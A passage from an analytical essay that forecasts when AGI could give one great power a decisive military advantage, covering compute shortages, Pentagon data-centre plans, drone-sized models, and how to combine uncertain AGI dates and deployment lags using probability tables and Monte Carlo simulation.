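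AI research would compete with the military for chips. AI 2027 forecasts that the share of the leading company's computing power that serves customers will fall from 30 percent in 2025 to 13 percent in late 2027, while the share for research experiments rises from 5 to 35 percent. The company's total computing power grows so much that customers still get far more than before. But giving the military a large share during an intelligence explosion would slow the research that was supposed to keep its country ahead.

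A government could take over civilian chips in an emergency, but it would then have to connect them to secret data or move them into secure buildings. Building a data centre takes longer than installing chips in a finished one, which takes weeks to a few months, judging by the experience of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing.

### Military data centres

Ordinary office work would not need many chips. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's 85,000 employees each used about a million output tokens a day in 2026. If all three million Pentagon staff did the same, with requests of the middle length in the earlier table, they would need about 280 racks, or 20,000 chips. But if each had a copy of the AI working around the clock on long documents, they would need about a million chips. At the 1.7 kilowatts per chip that AI 2027 assumes, those chips would draw about 1.8 gigawatts, nearly as much as all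 of OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025.

At present, limited access to AI tools seems to hold Pentagon staff back more than a shortage of chips does. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who said they could do as much in 20 minutes at home, with a paid AI subscription, as in four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an email inbox, and more chips would not fix either problem. This is one person's account.

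Classified work needs separate computing capacity. The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies in May cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, its categories for classified data (Noury 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). There is no known public count of the chips that serve those networks. CoreWeave and Leidos plan to run an AI cloud in data centres accredited for secret intelligence work (Constantin 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*).

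The Pentagon considers its current computing power inadequate. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes "fragmented, disconnected" clusters of chips that it bought as needs arose, and requests $46 billion for AI infrastructure in fiscal 2027. The money would pay for regional computing centres near the major military commands and for computers in containers that units could take with them. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan for hardened data centres and their first chips. The two sums may overlap, and Congress had approved neither at the time of the requests.

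For comparison, OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If Congress provided the full $46 billion, the Pentagon could probably build enough computing power to serve any group of a few thousand specialists and handle most office work, but it still could not give every soldier a team of AI planners.

Power supply and politics may slow construction. Two companies plan large data centres on Army land, at Fort Bliss in Texas by 2027 and at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah by 2029, according to the Polish news report *Pentagon chce centrów danych dla AI. Kongres chce kontroli* (XYZ). The Fort Bliss site may need more electricity than about 460,000 customers use. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that the House defence spending bill would require scrutiny of such projects. In 2025, President Trump ordered officials to find sites, so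 these data centres would open two to four years after the order.

A data centre on a base also does not belong entirely to the armed forces. KXXV's *Military use and development of data centers* says private developers carry the financial risk of the Army projects and can sell spare computing power commercially.

### Computing power on weapons

A drone that loses its link to these data centres needs a model that fits on board, and memory is likely to be the obstacle. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed. If a drone had 32 gigabytes of memory, its model would have to be about a sixteenth of that size.

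Developers keep finding ways to get the same skill from smaller models. If the size needed for a given skill halved every year, the drone could run a model as capable as Kimi K2.6 in four years. AI 2027 assumes that leading models will shrink fivefold during 2027 alone while becoming more capable. At that rate, it would take less than two years.

Many drones could work without anything like AGI on board, because recognising a tank and steering towards it takes far less knowledge than planning a campaign. A small specialised model might be enough, and a large model could help engineers train it. Drones would need something like AGI only if they had to work out a new plan after losing contact with their commanders.

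Putting computers in containers near the front is a compromise. One rack could run hundreds or thousands of copies of the AI, and a short radio link would be harder to jam than a long one. But a rack of 72 chips needs about 120 kilowatts, and its generator and heat would make it easier to find.

### Data centres as targets

Large data centres concentrate much of a country's AI in a few places. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, one campus in Indiana held about 40 percent of Anthropic's computing power, and two sites in Memphis held about 90 percent of xAI's. An attacker could stop the chips without destroying them by cutting off their power or cooling.

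The effect of such an attack would depend on what the chips were doing. If a state was running 30 million copies and lost 40 percent of its chips, it would be left with 18 million copies, which would hurt a war economy that depended on them. A programme running 5,000 copies could move to other chips within hours if it had a backup of the model and secure computers ready.

At the current rate of growth in capacity, a country that lost half its chips would need about seven months to recover. In a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, deliveries might stop and the loss could last for years. The Pentagon therefore has good reason to harden and disperse its data centres in peacetime, although many small sites cost more to run than one large one.

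### How long a shortage would last

The time needed to overcome a shortage depends on its size and on how fast capacity grows:

years of delay = log(computing power needed ÷ computing power available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

| Shortage | Capacity doubles yearly | Capacity grows 3.4-fold | Capacity grows 3.4-fold and tasks need a third as much computing each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 1.9 years | 1 year |
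| 100 times | 6.6 years | 3.8 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 5.6 years | 3 years |

People who expect a shortage of computing power to slow the military use of AGI can cite the first two columns of delays. Demand for computing power is growing faster than supply, and the first AGI may be unusually expensive to run. Growth in supply may also slow. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks leading companies couldn't keep quadrupling their computing power for long unless AI greatly sped up economic growth.

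A shortage would favour the state with more chips. AI 2027 projects that China will have about 13 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2027. If the United States had five times as much as China, and China's computing power grew 3.4-fold a year, China would need about 1.3 years to reach the American starting point. If China also got its model six months after the United States, it would be about 1.8 years behind in the number of AI workers. A short lead in models could therefore become a longer lead in uses that need millions of copies.

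The opposing view, shown in the last column, is that falling costs would end the shortage within a year or two, and prices give this some support. OpenAI's GPT-4o cost four to six times less at launch than GPT-4 had. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6, about as capable as the best model of the previous August, cost 7.5 times less per token than OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guesses that about half of GPT-5.5's price is profit, so the difference in running costs was probably closer to fourfold.

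These prices show that the cost of a given level of capability falls quickly. A military that needs the newest model to stay ahead of its rival would still pay the highest price, and by the time that model was cheap, the rival could probably afford something similar. Falling costs would make M earlier, but they could also shorten the time before the rival catches up.

A stronger reply is that some of the most important military work needs few copies. *Counting AGIs* estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of people have driven recent progress in AI. If 5,000 copies were enough for a weapons laboratory, they would need about 25 racks, even when processing very long documents. A model ten times as demanding would need about 250 racks, or 18,000 chips drawing about 31 megawatts. OpenAI had about 60 times that much power at the end of 2025.

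This works well for research and for finding a way into a particular network, but less well for a cyberattack on a rival's whole armed forces, which might involve thousands of systems at once. The rival could also use its own chips for defence. If it ran 500,000 copies of a slightly weaker model to check and repair its software, the attacker's 5,000 copies might find little left to exploit.

### Which routes would take longer

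The added years below are rough judgements based on these calculations. They apply to a state that has the model but has not prepared enough chips in advance.

| Military use | What it needs | Delay from computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations and weapons research | A few thousand copies | 0 to 1 year |
| AI staff throughout the armed forces | 20,000 to a million chips on secure networks | 1 to 4 years |
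| Drones that plan for themselves when jammed | A capable model small enough to fit on board | 2 to 4 years |
| Outbuilding a rival | Hundreds of millions of H100s' worth of chips | 3 to 5 years |

The last row follows from Milkweed's figures. Matching the world's billion or so knowledge workers all at once would take about 500 million H100s, roughly 30 times what was running at the end of 2025. Reaching that number would take just under three years if capacity grows 3.4-fold each year, and five years if it only doubles each year. One country would need fewer chips, but it has only part of the supply. The economic route is therefore the most sensitive to a shortage, which fits Sytsma's finding that scarce hardware can keep a lead from growing.

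These delays add their full length to L only if no other work can happen during the wait. In the earlier example, upgrading existing forces took eight years. If the army had to wait four years for a model that fitted on its drones before it could start, L would be 12 years. If it spent two of those four years building the drones, L would be ten. On the 20-year route to new weapons, a three-year wait for data centres might add nothing, because design and testing could begin with a few thousand copies and the factories would take longer than the data centres.

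## How to combine uncertain dates and uncertain lags

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, how long a shortage of chips would last, or how long most other parts of the military lag would take. A forecast of the military date therefore needs a probability for each possible date instead of a single year. The formula M = A + L still holds, but A and L now each stand for a range of possible values.

### Nine possible dates

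All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI will arrive in 2029, 2035 or 2050, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. For the lag, she uses the 2, 8 and 20 years of the software, upgrade and new-weapons routes, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The lag probabilities reflect her uncertainty about which route will be enough to give one state the advantage.

If learning the value of A wouldn't change her probabilities for L, the two are independent and she can multiply their probabilities. For example, the probability of AGI in 2029 followed by a two-year lag is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The table gives the military date and its probability for all nine combinations.

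| AGI arrives | Lag of 2 years | Lag of 8 years | Lag of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2031 (6%) | 2037 (15%) | 2049 (9%) |
| 2035 | 2037 (8%) | 2043 (20%) | 2055 (12%) |
| 2050 | 2052 (6%) | 2058 (15%) | 2070 (9%) |

AGI has a 70 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2035, but the military advantage has a 6 percent chance of arriving by then, because only one of the nine combinations puts the advantage that early. The chance of the advantage rises to 29 percent by the end of 2040 and 58 percent by the end of 2050.

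The median military date (M), the first date by which the chance of a shift is at least half, is 2049. The median AGI date (A) is 2035 and the median lag (L) is eight years, which add up to only 2043. Medians don't generally add, because a median doesn't reflect how far the later possibilities extend. The latest AGI date is 15 years after the median, while the earliest is only six years before it, and the lags are skewed in the same way. Averages do add, so an average AGI date of late 2037 and an average lag of 10.4 years give an average military date of early 2048.

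The six-year difference between 2043 and 2049 matters less than it seems to, because the chance has already reached 49 percent by 2043 and the example has no dates between the two. With more finely spaced dates, the median would fall between them.

Real forecasts can be much more lopsided. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put a 10 percent chance on AI fully automating a leading company's coding by mid-2027, a 50 percent chance by mid-2032 and a 90 percent chance by 2085. His 90 percent date is more than 50 years after his median, while his 10 percent date is only five years before it.

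### If the lag depends on when AGI arrives

A and L may not be independent. In the next table, the forecaster gives each AGI date and each lag the same probability as before but pairs the dates and lags differently.

| AGI date and lag | Military date | Early AGI goes with short lags | Early AGI goes with long lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 + 2 | 2031 | 20% | 0 |
| 2029 + 8 | 2037 | 10% | 0 |
| 2029 + 20 | 2049 | 0 | 30% |
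| 2035 + 8 | 2043 | 40% | 40% |
| 2050 + 2 | 2052 | 0 | 20% |
| 2050 + 8 | 2058 | 0 | 10% |
| 2050 + 20 | 2070 | 30% | 0 |

The pairing makes a large difference to the chance that the advantage has arrived by a given year.

| By the end of | Early AGI goes with short lags | A and L independent | Early AGI goes with long lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 20% | 6% | 0 |
| 2040 | 30% | 29% | 0 |
| 2045 | 70% | 49% | 40% |
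| 2050 | 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 2060 | 70% | 91% | 100% |

The average military date is early 2048 in all three cases, but the spread differs. The standard deviation, which measures how far dates typically lie from the average, is about 15 years if early AGI goes with short lags, 11 if A and L are independent and five if early AGI goes with long lags. A defence ministry preparing for 2032 would learn little from separate forecasts of A and L unless it also knew how they were related.

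Early AGI may go with a short lag, partly because fast AI progress could cause both. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) explains that if training AGI takes relatively little computing power, it can't take vastly more than training an AI that does a fifth of cognitive work. Developers would also cross that gap faster, because their largest training runs would still use a small share of the world's chips and they could quickly raise that share. When Davidson cut the typical computing power needed for AGI 100,000-fold, the median date for AI that could do all cognitive work moved from 2043 to 2034, and the median time to get there from a fifth of that work fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. The dates are old, but the link between earlier AGI and a shorter transition may still hold.

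The AI Futures Project found a similar pattern. In 17 percent of its simulations, AI's improving research judgement sped up later improvements at least as strongly as in the AI 2027 scenario. The share was 35 percent among simulations in which AI surpassed the best programmers in 2027.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear because the modellers assumed part of the relationship. The AI Futures Project assumed that AIs that improve quickly at coding also tend to improve quickly at research judgement. Davidson linked several of his inputs and thought he had probably made the links too strong, which would make extreme outcomes too common.

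The opposite pattern could arise because an early AGI would find armed forces unprepared. Suppose an army's drones, factories and data centres will be ready in 2045 whatever happens in AI research, and connecting a new model to them takes two years. Then

M = the later of (A + 2 years) and 2045

If AGI arrives in 2029, the army has to wait for its equipment and L is 16 years. If it arrives in 2035, L is ten years, and if it arrives in 2050, L is only two. L also shrinks with later arrival on the slow adoption view, if the military transformation will take until the 2050s regardless of when AGI arrives.

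A later AGI might also have a faster takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI Futures Project's model, is not sure about linking early AGI with a fast takeoff. Part of him expects the reverse, because by a later date the world would have built up vast computing power, and the first methods to reach AGI would probably use it inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for quick improvement.

Both patterns could hold, each for a different part of the lag. Early AGI probably goes with a short takeoff but a long wait for equipment. It would then go with a shorter total lag if a cyberattack were enough for the advantage, and a longer one if the leader needed a large drone force. If the forecaster measures the lag from superintelligence instead of AGI, takeoff becomes part of A, which removes the main reason to expect early dates to go with short lags.

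### Faster work, or no advantage at all

The example so far assumes that AI does not speed up the fielding of weapons. If AI cuts the 20-year route to 11 years, the three dates that depended on it move from 2049, 2055 and 2070 to 2040, 2046 and 2061. With A and L independent again, the median of M falls from 2049 to 2043. The average falls by only 2.7 years, because the nine-year cut applies to a route with a probability of 0.3. The chance of an advantage by the end of 2035 stays at 6 percent, since only the two-year route could produce one that soon.

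The example also assumes that the advantage comes eventually. It might not, because nuclear deterrence may survive, rivals may keep pace, or AGI may never arrive. An article in Lawfare argues that the most important geostrategic question is whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence, not who develops it. A forecaster who takes that argument seriously needs to include a probability that the advantage never comes.

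Call that probability q. If it is the same for all nine combinations,

chance of an advantage by a given year = (1 − q) × chance by that year if it ever comes

With the original lags and a q of 40 percent, the chance by the end of 2040 falls from 29 to 17 percent. The chance reaches only 60 percent by 2070 and stays there. The forecaster could give her median as 2049, as before, if she counts only the futures in which the advantage comes, or as 2058 if she also counts those in which it never does. If q were above 50 percent, the chance would never reach 50 percent, so there would be no median date across all futures.

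But q may vary by route, since a rival has more time to respond to new weapons than to a surprise cyberattack. Suppose the two-year route always works when it applies, while rivals prevent the advantage half the time on the other two. The overall probability of "never" is still 40 percent. But the chance by the end of 2035 stays at 6 percent instead of falling to 4, and the chance by the end of 2040 is about 22 percent instead of 17. The same long-run chance of 60 percent can therefore be consistent with different levels of danger in the next few years.

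The definition of the advantage also affects q. The forecaster might give "never" a probability of 5 percent for a local edge and 80 percent for the ability to disarm a nuclear rival.

New evidence can raise q even as AGI gets closer. In Sytsma's simulations, leads faded in about a fifth of cases. Sytsma advises governments to watch how strongly AI deployment and investment reinforce a lead, as well as how capable the models are. If the follower kept catching up in both deployment and hardware, the forecaster could move A earlier and still lower her estimate of the chance that the leader ever gains an advantage.

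### Running the sum thousands of times

Three dates and three lags are easy to follow but too coarse for a serious forecast. A computer simulation can handle many more possibilities by running the same sum thousands of times with different numbers. This is called a Monte Carlo simulation. For M, each run would work as follows:

1. Draw a milestone date at random from the forecast of A.
2. Draw the length of takeoff and of each military stage, making some lengths depend on the milestone date if there is reason to.
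3. Combine the stages as in a stage-lag model, and take the quickest route that is good enough as L.
4. Work out when the rival matches or counters the capability.
5. Record the leader's date if it gets there first, or "never" if it never gains an advantage.

The estimated chance that the advantage arrives by 2040 is the share of runs in which it has arrived by then. With 10,000 runs, an estimate of 6 percent would usually be within half a percentage point of the result from an unlimited number of runs. An estimate this precise can still be wrong if the inputs are wrong. In the example, changing only how A and L were related moved the chance of arrival by 2032 from zero to 20 percent.

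Some random draws will contradict what people already know. When Davidson ran 10,000 simulations, he redrew most of the inputs whenever they implied that AI could already take over more than 1 percent of the economy's cognitive work. As a result, the median gap in training requirements between AI that could do a fifth of cognitive work and AI that could do all of it fell from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. A simulation of M should likewise discard runs in which a milestone that no one has observed is already past, or in which an army fields a drone before any factory could make it.

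### How existing models treat delays

Existing models simulate parts of this process, mainly AI progress and economic growth. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the world economy as AI takes over more tasks. In the model, investment buys computing power, which automates work, and the automated work produces output, some of which funds more investment.

Many of the delays in *GATE* take the form of rising costs. Faster growth in computing power makes each additional unit more expensive:

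cost multiple = [(1 + x)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ × x)

Here x is the computing power added in a year as a multiple of what already exists, and χ sets how steeply costs rise. This version is simplified by setting another cost parameter to 1. Epoch AI uses values of χ above 2, partly because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. If χ is 3, for example, the price per unit is about 1.1 times normal when the stock grows by a tenth in a year, 2.3 times normal when it doubles, and seven times normal when it quadruples.

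This curve suits some military stages better than others. A government can pay factories to run extra shifts or use more expensive suppliers, so production could follow a similar curve. But a unit that needs to see how its equipment survives two winters has to wait two winters, whatever the budget. A model of M would need to include both rising costs and fixed waiting times.

*GATE* has optional settings for other kinds of friction. Investors can be unsure how much AI will be able to automate, which makes them spend more cautiously. Workers whose jobs AI takes over can either move smoothly to other work or leave the labour force permanently, but the model doesn't include anything in between, such as a year of retraining. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the model still predicts explosive growth around the point of full automation with all three friction add-ons switched on.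 It predicts growth of 12 percent a year by the time AI has automated 40 percent of tasks.

That is useful evidence that these particular frictions may not be enough to prevent rapid growth, but it doesn't show that other frictions would fail too. *GATE* doesn't distinguish physical tasks from mental ones, although AI has made slower progress with physical work. It also has a single planner make all the economy's investment decisions, and that planner can commit money much faster than real investors would. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls it dubious that the best policy today is to invest $25 trillion in AI, as the model finds. It argues that spending on this scale is very unlikely, partly because nobody knows how much it would pay back. Because the model has only one planner, it has no rivals and cannot produce a window of advantage.

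Davidson's model assumes no delay between developing an AI and using it. It estimates when AI could "readily" automate a task, meaning that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them. The table shows how long AI took in his simulations to go from being able to readily automate a fifth of cognitive work to all of it, and his own estimates, adjusted for things the model left out.

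| Chance that takeoff is at least this fast | Simulations | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

He generally lengthened takeoff by about 30 percent, because companies would need time to put AI to work in research, move people to new tasks and gather data. But he also raised the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, in case AI made a sudden jump. His estimates are therefore more spread out than the simulation results, although the medians are almost the same.

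Davidson distinguishes how fast AI's capabilities grow from how fast its effects on the world grow. He expects caution and other delays to make the effects grow more slowly than the capabilities, but notes that competition could limit these delays in strategically important fields, and that AI well beyond human level might remove them. The military lag is a delay of this kind, and his model does not try to estimate it.

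The AI Futures Project models how automated coding leads to superintelligence. Its model allows computing power to keep growing after AI takes over research, but does not include AI speeding up chip production or the wider economy. The model gives a 43 percent chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within three years. Lifland raised this to 60 percent, mainly because of that omission. The project also notes that neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims to have a good model of the period after AI research is fully automated. Much of the military lag would fall in that period if the lag were measured from AGI.

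A forecaster could use these models for A and the length of takeoff, but she would have to model testing, production, training and a rival separately.

### Common errors

Reading a table of medians as if it described one future is the same mistake as adding medians. Davidson warns that his median for progress in chips and his median for progress in software generally come from different simulations. A report that gives median dates for AGI, superintelligence and a drone force may likewise describe a sequence that hardly ever occurs in its own simulations. Adding the shortest plausible lag to the earliest plausible date is worse. In the example, AGI in 2029 has a 30 percent chance and a two-year lag has a 20 percent chance, so if the two are independent, the chance of both is only 6 percent.

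A forecaster can also easily count the same delay twice. Suppose a forecast of A gives the date when AI is in wide use across government. That date already includes some of the work of approving models and training staff. If that part takes three years and the forecaster includes it again in L, all nine military dates will be three years too late. Similarly, the 11-year average for large American weapon programmes already includes most testing, so adding four years for testing would count most of it twice. With Davidson's dates, the risk is leaving a delay out, because they exclude adoption and L has to include all of it.

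L will also be too long if the forecaster assumes every stage starts at AGI when the army has already done some of the work. If five years of an eight-year upgrade were complete when AGI arrived in 2035, the advantage could come in 2038, not 2043.

A forecaster who ignores the rival mistakes the date a state will field a capability for the date it will gain an advantage. Including the rival but drawing its date independently can be just as misleading. Suppose states X and Y have identical prospects, and the forecaster draws a fielding date for each separately from the nine combinations. In about 42 percent of runs, X would field the capability at least three years before Y, purely by chance. But many events would affect both dates. If AGI proved hard to build, both states would be late, and if X made a breakthrough, Y might copy it within months. The simulation should therefore draw the shared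 causes once and use them for both states, then draw separately only what differs, such as how well each army adopts new equipment.

### Published forecasts of the military date

Apparently no one has published a forecast of M that gives a probability for each year in which AI might give one great power a decisive military advantage over another. AI 2027 dates new weapons within particular scenarios but does not assign a probability to each possible year. Sytsma's simulations start from AGI and measure economic gaps, so they could help estimate L on the economic route, but they do not produce a date for a decisive military advantage.

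The closest substitute is will_aldred's Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (2024). In October 2025, its 34 forecasters put the chance at 30 percent. Forecasters on a related question gave an 8 percent chance of a third world war within five years of AGI. Metaculus users apparently think deterrence could end without a world war. They also doubt that a company would hold the resulting power. In November 2025, 59 forecasters gave a 6 percent chance on will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024).

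Combining the deterrence forecast with one for AGI gives a rough joint probability. In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032. If both forecasts use the same definition of AGI, and the timing of AGI doesn't affect whether deterrence holds, there is a 0.5 × 0.3 = 15 percent chance that AGI arrives by October 2032 and deterrence no longer holds five years later. Without that second assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero, if deterrence fails only when AGI arrives after October 2032, to 30 percent, if it fails only when AGI arrives by then.

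Even the 15 percent would not be a forecast of a decisive advantage, because deterrence could break down if both sides became able to destroy each other's weapons. That would make a crisis more dangerous without giving either side the advantage. The estimate is also weak evidence, since it comes from a small group of forecasters answering a hypothetical question.

*Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, a joint project of the Institute for Security and Technology and Metaculus, asked professional forecasters about nearer events. Most of its questions are about steps in the next five years or so, such as putting AI into nuclear command systems or fielding particular weapons. The answers are forecasts of adoption, which is only one part of the lag. One question is whether the United States or China will have integrated a neural network into its nuclear command, control and communications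 before 2028, but the answer will be judged on what is public in 2038. Scoring a forecast of M might require a similar wait, because a government that had learned how to disarm its rival would have good reason to keep it secret.
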